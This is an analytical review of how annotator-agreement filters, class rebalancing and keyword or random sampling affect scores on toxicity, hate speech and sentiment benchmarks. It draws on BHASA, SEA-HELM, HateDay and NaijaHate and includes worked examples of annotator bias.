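Leong and colleagues report neither an agreement filter nor rebalancing for these data. They drew up to 1,000 texts at random from each source and checked that each sample had the same mix of labels and text lengths as its source. This is good practice, but it also preserves the effects of any filtering or rebalancing by the original builders. If they had removed contested posts from a source, a random sample of it would lack them too.

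The largest documented loss came from missing data rather than agreement filtering. Leong and colleagues dropped 1,140 of the original 3,300 tweets (35%) in the Thai toxicity set because the label was missing or the tweet was no longer available. Toxic tweets may well disappear more often than harmless ones, since platforms remove them and writers delete them. If so, the remaining set has a lower share of toxic tweets than the original, and perhaps milder ones. Leong and colleagues don't compare the class shares before and after, so the size of this effect is unknown.

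The paper's appendix on data quality covers only causal reasoning, where a model has to pick the likely cause or effect of an event, but it shows that high annotator agreement does not rule out errors in a dataset. Professionals had translated the dataset and its annotators had agreed almost perfectly, yet all 500 Thai questions asked for an effect when half should have asked for a cause. An agreement filter would probably have kept all of them.

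The Tamil sentiment data have only two classes, which affected the models' error rates. The models were instructed to answer "positive" or "negative", but GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 still answered "neutral" more than 50 times, and each of these answers counted as an error. GPT-4 was wrong on 16% of the 999 reviews, and "neutral" answers may account for about a third of those errors.

#### What changed in SEA-HELM

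Susanto and colleagues list the source datasets but do not explain how they sampled, filtered or balanced the sentiment and toxicity data. The two dataset descriptions from AI Singapore give sizes and sources but no label counts or agreement figures. Anyone who downloads the data can count the labels, but finding out which posts the original annotators disagreed on would require their votes, which neither description includes.

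Small differences in size suggest that the samples changed. BHASA had 999 Tamil reviews because one had no label, while SEA-HELM has 1,000 plus five examples for prompts. The Javanese and Sundanese sentiment sets have 394 texts each, six fewer than the Indonesian set, although NusaX contains the same texts in every language. AI Singapore gives no reason for either difference.

The Thai sentiment set may have changed more. In BHASA it had a fourth class for questions, which GPT-4 wrongly assigned to 212 texts when prompted in English. Leong and colleagues suggested dropping that class in future, and the example prompt in SEA-HELM lists only positive, negative and neutral. The sample still has 1,000 texts, so the team either replaced the questions with other texts, which would change the class mix, or relabelled them, which would change the answer key.

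The benchmarks also use different metrics. BHASA used macro-F1 for most of these sets, whereas SEA-HELM uses "weighted accuracy", which Susanto and colleagues do not define. The class mix hardly matters if this means balanced accuracy, but it does matter if the measure is closer to ordinary accuracy. SEA-HELM then rescales each score to allow for random guessing. With two classes and a baseline of 50%, a linear rescaling would double every difference. When contested tweets are removed, the imaginary model's balanced accuracy rises from 79% to 92.5%, which would become a rise from 59 to 85 after rescaling.

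Comparing a Thai score from BHASA with one from SEA-HELM can't show whether models have improved, because the classes, the metric and possibly the texts differ.

### A Filipino set that balances and then checks

The Filipino part of SEA-HELM has a fuller description in *Batayan* (Montalan, Layacan and colleagues, 2025). The team needed a fixed number of entries for each task, so it first drew five times as many, with equal numbers from each class. It then removed very short or long texts and those with too many grammatical errors. Groups of three native speakers judged whether the remaining texts were complete, fluent and suitable for the task, and only entries that passed every applicable check went into the benchmark. When too few passed, the team corrected some of those that had failed.

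The builders balance first and filter second, but the spare entries let them restore equal classes at the end. Five times as many entries would be just about enough even for a filter as strict as the unanimity rule on Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets, which keeps about one offensive tweet in four. But the checks concern text quality, and people can agree that a sentence is fluent while disagreeing about whether it is toxic.

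It is unclear how far the checks applied to the sentiment and toxicity data, which are tweets about Philippine elections in a mixture of Tagalog and English. Montalan and colleagues write that the teams evaluated each sample in each task, but also that native review covered every task except these two, where they wanted to keep the language as people had written it. If the checks did apply, a rule against sentence fragments would remove many ordinary tweets.

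The tweets came from a hate speech dataset, and three native speakers relabelled them as positive, negative or neutral. The team could balance the sentiment classes only after this relabelling, but the description of the sampling does not mention this step. The team may instead have balanced the initial sample by hate speech label.

Agreement on the new labels was high, with a kappa of 0.82. If the three classes were about equally common and nearly all disagreements were two to one, annotators would have split on about 18% of the tweets. In describing the relabelling, Montalan and colleagues do not say whether they gave these tweets the majority label, discussed each one or dropped them. If a model did 22 points worse on contested tweets, as BERT did on HateXplain, dropping them would raise its accuracy by about four points.

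### A merged set that may have lost its middle class

*A Bilingual Malay-English Social Media Dataset for Binary Hate Speech Detection* (Tan and Ong, 2025) combines five public sources into a set of 26,985 posts. Tan and Ong describe the set as balanced, with 12,343 posts labelled as hate (46%) and 14,642 as non-hate. A program assigned the labels for two of the Malay sources, so those posts have no annotator votes to filter by or report.

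All the English posts come from HateXplain, which has three classes. To get two classes, Tan and Ong had to merge the offensive posts with the hateful or the normal ones, or leave them out. They probably left them out. HateXplain has 19,229 posts with a majority label, and about 28% of such posts in its test set are offensive. Removing that share of all 19,229 would leave about 13,800 posts, close to the 13,609 English posts in the merged set. Removing duplicates or very short posts could also have reduced the number.

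Dropping the offensive class would act as a partial agreement filter, because HateXplain's annotators disagreed most about that class. Based on the disagreement rates in the test set, the share of contested posts would fall from about 49% to 42%. Dropping the class would also remove the posts that lie between hateful and normal, which a deployed detector must classify as one or the other.

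## Curated test sets compared with random samples of posts

A random sample of posts resembles what a deployed detector would process. But because almost all posts are harmless, the sample must be large to include enough toxic posts to test a model, and few researchers have labelled one that large.

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a random sample of 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022. The sample covers eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and English-language tweets from four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators labelled each tweet, and all three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

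The team then tested publicly available hate speech classifiers, including Perspective. Their average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, whose sentences come mostly from templates, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. The models may work on curated text and fail on real tweets, but these three numbers aren't enough to establish that.

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of hateful posts, so it would score about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. The models beat a random ranking by 18 percentage points on HateCheck and by a factor of 13 on HateDay.

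The rarity of hateful tweets could produce a fall of this size even if the models separated hateful from harmless posts equally well on both sets. For a rough calculation, suppose a model's scores for hateful posts and for all other posts follow two bell curves of equal width. The curves would have to be about one standard deviation apart for the model to reach an average precision of 87% when 69% of posts are hateful. If only 0.7% of posts were hateful, the same model would get about 3%. Real scores don't follow such neat curves, and the HateDay models scored higher than this.

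The 40% on academic datasets is harder to interpret without their class shares. English hate speech datasets are about 31% hateful on average. If these academic sets had a similar mix, 40% would be a poor score in itself, only a little better than a random ranking would get.

### The same models on curated and random Nigerian tweets

In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison, using tweets from one country and one set of annotation guidelines. They collected 2.2 billion tweets by users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. Four Nigerian annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, with three votes per tweet.

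The team built three test sets:

- **Held-out tweets** came from the training data, which the team had found with keywords and a classifier. A little over a quarter were hateful.
- **Top-scored tweets** were about 2,000 tweets to which at least one of ten models had given a high score. Half were hateful.
- **Random tweets** numbered 30,000, of which 49 (0.16%) were hateful and about 1.6% offensive.

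The table gives average precision for some of the models. BERTweet was pretrained on English tweets, HateBERT on abusive posts and NaijaXLM-T on Nigerian tweets.

| Model | Held-out | Top-scored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T, trained on NaijaHate | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |
| BERTweet, trained on NaijaHate | 83.6% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| HateBERT, trained on NaijaHate | 67.8% | 78.6% | 7.6% |
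| Perspective | – | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | – | 60.3% | 3.1% |
| XLM-T, trained on HateXplain | 84.2% (HateXplain posts) | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Random ranking | about 28% | 50% | 0.16% |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual test sets overstate real-world performance by at least a factor of two. This is correct for average precision, and even cautious. But the scores look different when compared with those of a random ranking (last row). On the top-scored tweets, Perspective and GPT-3.5 are only about ten points above a random ranking, and the model trained on HateXplain is barely above it. On random tweets, BERTweet scores only 34%, but that is about 200 times what a random ranking would get.

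According to the study's figures, moderators who read the 1% of tweets that a good model scores highest find about 60% of the hateful ones. In the random sample, they would read 300 tweets to find about 29 hateful ones, so roughly one flagged tweet in ten is hateful. The false positive rate at this threshold is only about 0.9%. If the set were balanced by dropping harmless tweets at random, the same model would have a precision of 98% at the same threshold.

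A precision of one in ten is too low for automatic removal. No threshold gave NaijaXLM-T both precision and recall above 0.5, and its best F1 was 0.395. Its ranking is still useful to a small team of moderators, though. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, so moderators who read the top 1% would review about 9,200 tweets a day, with a recall of 60%. Raising recall to 76% would mean reviewing about 92,000 a day.

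The models ranked in roughly the same order on all three sets, so the curated sets were a fair guide to which models are better, but a poor guide to the size of the gaps between them. BERTweet leads HateBERT by 10 points on the top-scored tweets and by 26 on the random ones.

All the results on random tweets are based on 49 hateful examples. A recall of 60% measured on 49 tweets has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so small differences between the weaker models could be due to chance.

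### What else makes random tweets hard

Prevalence can account for much of the fall in average precision, but it doesn't explain which mistakes the models make or why they do much worse in some languages than in others.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) expanded the collection to 540,000 tweets from the same day. They tested detectors only on the random part, which has 30,000 tweets per language or country. Annotators applied Twitter's hateful conduct policy, and an average of 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages violated it. This is well below HateDay's 0.7%, probably because the policy defines hate speech more narrowly.

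For each language, the team tested Perspective and up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers, such as a BERT model trained on HateXplain. Perspective ranked tweets best in all eight languages.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 |
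| English | 58 | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 |

The scores do not fall steadily with prevalence down the table, which suggests that other factors matter too. Turkish has the second-highest rate of hateful tweets but the lowest score, about four times that of a random ranking. Portuguese has the lowest rate and the third-highest score. The Portuguese score is based on only 32 tweets, but the Turkish score is hard to attribute to chance.

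Offensive tweets that don't attack anyone's identity were the largest source of false alarms, making up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score, averaged across languages. Other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, or depended on context or spelling. In a random sample, merely offensive posts far outnumber hateful ones (by about ten to one in the Nigerian tweets), so a model that confuses the two will mostly flag posts that are merely offensive. This weakness doesn't show up in a balanced test set that contains few offensive posts.

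The targets of hate also differ between curated and random samples. Tonneau and colleagues found that academic datasets concentrate on different groups from those attacked in HateDay. In the Nigerian study, for example, a classifier trained only on hate against Fulani herdsmen did badly on other kinds, such as misogyny. The classifier trained on US posts from HateXplain flagged a common Hausa greeting because one of its words is spelled like an antisemitic slur.

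Keyword searches miss most of the natural variety in hateful tweets. In NaijaHate, about 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the keywords that the team had used to find training examples, compared with 7.5% of the hateful tweets found with those keywords. Rahman and colleagues had already seen a narrow vocabulary affect older detectors, whose accuracy dropped sharply on tweets collected without a keyword filter.

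A random sample is easier than a keyword sample in one respect. Most of its harmless tweets are about everyday matters and are easy to classify as harmless, whereas the harmless tweets in a keyword sample often contain slurs. A model can therefore have both a low average precision and a low false positive rate on random tweets, as happened in Nigeria.

#### A newer model on the same day's tweets

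Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. They gave it a definition of hate speech but no labelled examples, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether each tweet was hate speech. In every language, it reached high recall only with very low precision.

The comparison may be a little unfair to GPT-5.1. Its prompt defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, and listed age, disability and caste among the protected characteristics. The annotators' definition required a direct attack or incitement to violence, and its list of protected groups did not name these three. Some of the model's false alarms may be tweets that were hateful under the prompt's definition but not the annotators'. Because so few tweets are hateful, even a small mismatch can greatly lower precision. If 1% of all tweets were hateful under only the broader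 definition, a model that followed its prompt perfectly would have a precision of about 22%.

### High agreement overall, low agreement on hate

If annotators agree on 93.4% of a random sample, an agreement filter would remove only about one tweet in 15. HateDay is still a hard test, so a test set can be hard even when annotators agree on most of its posts.

The overall figure is a poor guide to the hateful tweets, because nearly all the tweets it covers are harmless. On the larger collection, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.50.

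Tonneau and colleagues counted how many of the three annotators had marked each of 423 hateful tweets as hate. All three had marked 103 of the tweets, two had marked 151, and only one had marked 169. A tweet could count as hateful with a single vote because annotators discussed tweets without a majority, and the lead author reviewed every tweet that anyone had marked as hate. A filter that required three votes for "hateful" would drop about three quarters of the hateful tweets but very little of the whole sample.

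The OffensEval tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues relabelled show something similar. The team projected its annotators' votes onto the 400,000 tweets it had collected and compared the relabelled tweets with the result.

| | OffensEval sample | Projected pool |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a three-to-two split | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| Offensive tweets | 25% | 11% |
| Offensive tweets with a three-to-two split | 20% | 39% |
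| Offensive tweets with a unanimous label | 45% | 30% |

The two collections look alike in the first row, and Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that a small share of contested tweets may be natural on Twitter. The larger difference seems to be in the share of offensive tweets, which the contest's organisers deliberately raised. In the last two rows, calculated from the published counts, offensive tweets in the pool are twice as likely to be contested as those in the contest.

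These counts also allow a rough estimate of how much each difference affects F1. The imaginary model from the previous section, which has a fixed accuracy at each level of agreement, would have an F1 of 0.79 on the OffensEval sample and 0.60 on the pool. F1 would fall from 0.79 to 0.74 if only the mix of agreement levels changed to match the pool, and to 0.67 if only the share of offensive tweets did. About two thirds of the gap therefore comes from the class share and one third from contested tweets.

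That split depends on several assumptions. The votes on the pool are projected, and the pool is a keyword collection, not a random sample of Twitter. The broader OffensEval guidelines, which counted profanity as offensive, probably made many offensive tweets easy to agree on. The split also assumes that, at each level of agreement, the model is equally accurate on both collections, though the HateDay and NaijaHate results give some reason to doubt this.

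Even so, it is hard to attribute the better-looking scores on curated sets mainly to contested posts, because class shares have a far larger effect at the 0.2% or 0.7% prevalence of random samples than at 11%. Contested posts probably matter more for recall, since they make up a large part of the hateful class. They may also account for some of the false alarms, because HateXplain's annotators disagreed most about whether posts were offensive or hateful.

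The balance is probably different for sentiment, where the classes are less lopsided and people disagree more. The McGill tweets fit that description, with unanimous labels on only about a third, but they came mostly from keyword searches and so don't show natural rates either. If ordinary tweets are even roughly similar, removing contested posts would distort a sentiment score much more than it distorts accuracy on hate speech, and class rarity would distort it much less.

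## Whose judgments survive the filter

An agreement filter reduces the effect of an annotator's bias if few other annotators share it. If most share it, their votes match, so the posts pass the filter and the biased labels look certain.

### Individual and shared bias

One strict annotator can strongly affect which posts end up in a test set while having little effect on the labels. Suppose five people independently label a harmless post. Four of them each have a 5% chance of wrongly calling it toxic, and the fifth, who is unusually strict, has a 50% chance. The majority label will still be right more than 99% of the time, because the others usually outvote the strict annotator. Requiring unanimity removes nearly all the remaining errors, but it keeps only 41% of such posts, compared with 77% if the fifth annotator were like the others.

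The effect is greatest when a few people do most of the labelling. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* uses the Gab Hate Corpus, for which 18 research assistants labelled 27,665 posts, an average of 5,109 each. A single strict assistant could decide whether nearly a fifth of the posts pass the filter.

Suppose 80% of the annotator pool misreads a dialect and would call certain harmless posts written in it toxic. With five annotators per post, the majority label on these posts is wrong 94% of the time. A unanimity rule keeps about a third of the posts, and 99.9% of those it keeps are mislabeled. The filter moves the test labels closer to the pool's majority opinion, whether or not that opinion is right.

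Some evidence suggests that annotators share a bias of this kind. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers told annotators that a text was in African American English or that its writer was probably Black. Annotators were then less likely to call the text offensive. The wording had not changed, so at least some of the "offensive" labels must have come from a lack of context, which no annotator of an ordinary dataset has.

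Annotators can also share a misunderstanding of the task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied people who rated the safety of chatbot replies. Some seem to have marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although they were told to judge only the reply. If most annotators in a pool made this mistake, an agreement filter would keep the resulting labels.

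### A minority view in a larger pool

People may judge a post differently if it attacks a group they belong to. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, cites evidence that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech against their own racial group.

Take a pool in which 10% of annotators belong to the group that a post targets. Of these, 90% would call the post toxic, as would 5% of everyone else:

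vote share for "toxic" = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135

chance that five random annotators all say "not toxic" = (1 − 0.135)^5 = 0.48

Nine in ten members of the targeted group would call the post toxic, yet it enters the test set as unanimously clean nearly half the time. A post on which 90% of all annotators agree passes the filter only slightly more often, 59% of the time.

The label would go against the group even without a filter, because a majority of five annotators would choose "not toxic" 98% of the time. But an unfiltered set with published votes would often show that someone had objected. The filter removes the posts with objections.

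Whether such a post passes depends mostly on whether any of its five annotators belongs to the group. If none does, which happens 59% of the time, the post passes 77% of the time, compared with 7% if at least one does. About 94% of the posts that pass therefore have no vote from the group.

The next table repeats the calculation for pools with different shares of group members.

| Group's share of the pool | Vote share for "toxic" | Majority label is "not toxic" | All five say "not toxic" |
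|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.084 | 99% | 64% |
| 10% | 0.135 | 98% | 48% |
| 30% | 0.305 | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 0.475 | 55% | 4% |

The filter removes more of these posts as the group's share of the pool grows. When half the pool belongs to the group, about 94% of these posts fail the unanimity rule. A builder who recruits a balanced pool and then requires unanimity therefore discards most of the posts where the balance made a difference.

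Real pools can be closer to the top of the table. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, report that the annotators of the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a large collection of offensive posts, were 82% White and 4% Black. Each post had three annotators. If they had been drawn at random from that pool, 88% of posts would have had no Black annotator. The same problem can arise with age, since older adults' views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly younger people who do paid annotation online, an example given in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021).

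The gap between 90% and 5% in the example is deliberately large. Measured differences between demographic groups are usually much smaller.

### Which annotators the answer key matches

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same texts. Their sentiment data included 14,071 texts and 1,481 annotators, with about four votes per text. About a third of the annotators had very low agreement with the majority.

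White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Average kappa did not differ significantly between men and women, or among conservatives (0.40), moderates (0.42) and liberals (0.38).

The racial difference is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. The published test statistic implies that race accounts for only about 0.3% of the variance in how well annotators matched the majority. It also implies about 2,390 observations, which is more than the number of annotators in the dataset. If the analysis counted some people more than once, the difference is less certain than it looks.

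Prabhakaran and colleagues studied majority votes, not agreement filters. A unanimity filter would make their comparison of the two groups impossible, because every annotator would match the label on every remaining post. The average kappa would be 1 for both groups, even if other members of those groups would have disagreed with the labels.

#### Beliefs and dialect

An annotator's beliefs can affect their ratings more than their race does. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 people in the US rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but no slurs.

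People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Black participants rated these posts as slightly more offensive than White participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Offensiveness ratings of the posts in African American English did not differ significantly by race, although the team had expected White participants to rate them as more offensive. People with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate the posts in African American English as racist (a correlation of 0.09).

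In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post received two ratings from White conservatives, two from White liberals and two from Black annotators. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

If a panel has such mixed beliefs, a unanimity filter would probably remove many prejudiced posts. A like-minded panel would agree on more of these posts, so the filter would keep more of them, and their labels would depend on which like-minded people the builder recruited. Agreement among such people doesn't prove that they are unbiased. Sap and colleagues point out that some dataset builders chose annotators for their liberal views, and that researchers have still found bias against African American English in some datasets with narrow annotator pools or detailed definitions.

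#### Raters from the targeted group

Fleisig and colleagues trained a model to predict how offensive individual people would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. Five people had rated each text, and the dataset included their demographic details and their answers to questions about online content. The team trained a second model to identify the group a text targeted.

The team combined the two models to estimate the average rating given by members of the targeted group. The average error was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model without information about the raters. This suggests that information about the raters helps predict how members of the targeted group will rate a text. But the study does not count how often their ratings conflicted with the majority's, so it can't show how many posts a filter would remove because of such conflicts.

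### How much demographics explain

The same studies suggest that group membership explains only part of the disagreement between annotators, so a builder could not fix an answer key just by recruiting the right mix of groups.

When Fleisig and colleagues predicted individual ratings from the text alone, the average error was 0.88. Adding either all the demographic details or the survey answers reduced it to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. Adding only race left the error at 0.88, and adding only gender or only age did not reduce it either.

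Even the best result may overstate the effect of group membership. Fewer than 9% of the combined profiles of demographics and survey answers matched more than one annotator, so a profile nearly always identified one person. The model could have learned that a particular person was strict without learning anything about that person's groups.

Wan and colleagues tried to predict how much annotators would disagree about a post. On the offensive posts, F1 was 66% with the text alone, 65% with the text and a list of all the annotators' demographic details, and 86% with the text and one annotator's details at a time. The last setup repeated each post once for every annotator, and the team acknowledges that this may have raised the score.

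People from the same group can also disagree strongly with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. They asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about 100 posts containing a slur against their own group. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

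Only 21 people took part, they received no training, and the posts were hard to judge because they came with little context. Agreement on whether to report a post was only slightly higher when annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group (0.18) than when they were told to assume the writer was outside it (0.15). In interviews, annotators connected their judgments to their upbringing and personal experience. A unanimity filter would probably remove many of these posts even if every annotator belonged to the group.

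These findings weaken the claim that filters mainly remove the judgments of demographic minorities. The removed judgments can still be valid, because a view can be sincere and well informed without being typical of a group. *IYKYK* also suggests that a dataset builder cannot rely on one or two group members to represent the rest of their group.

### What minority votes contain

*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) examines minority votes in two datasets of sexist posts that include individual votes. For each post, it compares the label chosen by the fewest annotators with the majority label.

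EDOS, one of the datasets, has three votes per post and divides sexism into 11 types. Pandya and colleagues identified five types that annotators easily overlook: threats, dehumanisation, backhanded compliments, condescending advice and support for the mistreatment of individual women. These made up 10.9% of the majority labels, 12.0% of the labels chosen by an expert and 26.1% of the minority labels. They conclude that minority votes often capture subtle and more harmful forms of sexism.

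Random slips would produce a similar pattern. An annotator choosing at random among the 11 types would pick one of these five 45% of the time, so a mixture of ordinary and careless labels could raise the share of these five from 11% to 26% even if the minority had no special insight.

To separate defensible judgments from mistakes, an expert reviewed 100 contested posts from each dataset and judged whether the minority label had a reasonable justification. In the dataset with five votes per post, the expert accepted 69% of the disagreements as valid. The test was fairly lenient, since many labels can be justified after the fact, and the margin of error on 100 posts is about ±9 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that an agreement filter would remove many defensible judgments along with the mistakes.

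A filter would probably also shrink the subtle classes, though Pandya and colleagues did not test one. The loss depends on how detailed the labels are. The minority label matched the expert's for 85% of EDOS posts when annotators judged only whether a post was sexist, and for 31% when they chose among 11 types of sexism. Unanimous labels will nearly always match the expert's, so a unanimity rule would remove perhaps a seventh of the posts in the first case and more than two thirds in the second.

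The study has no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so "minority" here means only the losing side of a vote.

#### Rules that a majority vote drops

Oesterling and colleagues looked for patterns in what different groups consider unsafe. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people, and described each conversation by features such as "the model changes the subject". They then trained a simple model for each demographic group to reproduce the group's majority votes using rules that combine these features, and another to reproduce the majority votes of all raters.

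Most groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority considered safe. For example, one rule for millennials covered kind replies that changed the subject after a user made a false claim. In one such conversation, the user claimed the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly, then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call such replies unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept them.

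The rules explained less of the disagreement for Gen Z, graduates, women and White raters, who were the largest groups in their categories. This fits the idea that a majority vote mostly reflects the largest groups.

The method's rules can only make a conversation more likely to count as unsafe, so it cannot detect cases where a group accepts something the majority calls unsafe, as might happen with reclaimed slurs. The 123 raters also seem to include 19 whom the dataset's builders had identified as spammers. The results show that majority votes can hide consistent group preferences, but not how often this happens in toxicity test sets, because the data are chatbot conversations rather than social media posts.

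### Removing annotators instead of posts

Fleisig and colleagues studied spam filtering that removes annotators, which changes the votes on every post those annotators labelled, so their study isn't direct evidence about agreement filters.

The team used the same 350 conversations and a survey in which 40 of 207 respondents were known spammers. They ranked annotators with three methods. The first was each person's average kappa with the others. The second, MACE, estimates how likely a person is to give the true answer. The third, CrowdTruth, scores people by their agreement with others while allowing for ambiguous items. The team then removed the lowest-ranked people and checked how many were spammers.

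On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine. On the conversations, kappa and MACE did slightly better than this baseline, but only when they removed less than 10% of the annotators. Their accuracy was highest when they removed 2% to 4%, although 15% of the annotators were spammers. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers fastest.

Removing annotators can make an agreement filter more harmful to minority views. In the earlier example, suppose that dropping the annotators who ranked lowest on agreement removed every member of the targeted group, who make up 10% of the pool. The vote share for "toxic" would fall from 0.135 to 0.05, and the chance that the post passes as unanimously clean would rise from 48% to 77%. The whole group would be removed only if its members disagreed with the others on many posts, since a few disagreements would not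 put them at the bottom of the ranking.

Leaving spammers in the pool also causes problems, since even a few can make the filter remove more toxic posts than harmless ones. If 5% of annotators always clicked "not toxic", a post that everyone else called toxic would fail a five-vote unanimity rule 23% of the time, while a clearly harmless post would always pass.

### Gaps in error rates between groups

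Fairness measures compare a model's error rates across groups. A common one is the difference in false positive rate between harmless posts that mention a given group and other harmless posts. An agreement filter can change this difference if annotators disagree more often about posts that mention the group.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 harmless posts mention a group and 1,000 don't. Whether or not a post mentions a group, a model wrongly flags 5% of those on which the annotators all agree, 15% of those with one dissenter and 40% of those on which the annotators split three to two.

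| Harmless posts | Five of five agree | Four of five agree | Three of five agree | False positive rate, all posts | False positive rate, unanimous posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 400 | 300 | 300 | 18.5% | 5% |
| Do not mention it | 700 | 200 | 100 | 10.5% | 5% |

The model's rate of wrongly flagged posts is eight points higher for posts that mention the group, but this gap disappears under a unanimity filter. Some of the gap may come from chance in how contested posts were labeled, so the unfiltered figure isn't exact either.

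*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* gives indirect evidence that agreement filtering could hide some of a classifier's higher error rate on posts about certain groups. Annotators disagreed more about the Gab posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. The researchers measured these stereotypes from word associations in a large body of text. A BERT classifier trained on the majority labels also made more errors on posts that mentioned such groups, both false alarms and misses. If the disagreements and errors fall on the same posts, a filter would hide part of the gap. This is an inference, because the study did not compare error rates before and after filtering.

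A gap in how a model treats different groups can survive agreement filtering. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) describes a test of Perspective on artificial sentences written to be clearly toxic or harmless. An early version of Perspective tended to give high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian". An agreement filter would probably keep these sentences, so the gap would remain. It could even look larger if the model treated the groups more equally on the contested posts that the filter removes. Filtering can also leave one group with fewer test items than another, which is why Röttger's team dropped every version of a disputed template at once.

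A bias that annotators share causes a different problem, because fairness measures depend on the labels. Suppose that 1,000 posts in a dialect are harmless according to its speakers, but the annotators label 200 of them toxic and a model flags the same 200. The measured false positive rate is zero, but it is 20% by the speakers' judgments. An agreement filter would not reveal the error if the annotators were unanimous.

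#### What rebalancing does to small groups

Dropping clean posts at random leaves each group's false positive rate the same on average, but it can leave too few posts to measure that rate reliably. Suppose a random sample has 9,600 clean posts, 288 of which mention a certain group, and the builder keeps only 400 clean posts to balance the classes. About 12 of them will mention the group. If the true false positive rate is 10%, there is a 28% chance that the model flags none of the 12, which would make the measured rate zero.

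Small samples can also make groups with the same true rate appear to differ. Some studies report the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. If four groups of 12 posts each all have a true rate of 10%, this difference averages about 17 percentage points by chance. With 288 posts per group, it averages about four.

Rebalancing changes differences in precision between groups even in large samples. Suppose a model has a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.10 on posts about each of two groups, but 10% of the posts about the first group are toxic and only 2% of those about the second. Precision is 0.49 for the first group and 0.15 for the second. If the builder keeps every toxic post but only one clean post in 24, precision rises to 0.96 and 0.81, and the gap shrinks from 34 points to 15, although the model's recall and false positive rate stay the same for both groups.

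The choice of annotators for the answer key also matters. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) tested toxicity models on judgments by members of the racial group that each post targeted. Recall was highest for the Black group and lower for the Asian, Latinx and White groups. The largest gap between groups was 0.29 for a model that ignored who the annotators were, and 0.17 for one that used both the annotator's group and the targeted group. These results show that a model's design can affect the gap, but not how filtering or rebalancing the test set would change it.

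#### Identity terms in keyword samples

Collecting posts by keyword can change group error rates in a way that random dropping cannot. If a builder searches for hate speech using the names of groups, many of the toxic posts will contain those names. A model trained on the collected posts may learn to treat the names as signs of toxicity. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* mentions an earlier finding that models trained on social media posts tended to classify "I am gay" as hate speech, because so much of the hate speech in those posts contains the word "gay".

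In a test set, the same search can distort the false positive rate for a group. If the search pairs group names with insults, even the harmless posts it finds are likely to quote or discuss hostility, and everyday mentions of the group will be rare. The measured rate would then probably overstate the rate for ordinary posts about that group. Groups whose names were not on the list may have too few posts to measure a rate. These effects follow from how the posts are selected, but none of the studies here measured them by testing one model on both kinds of sample.

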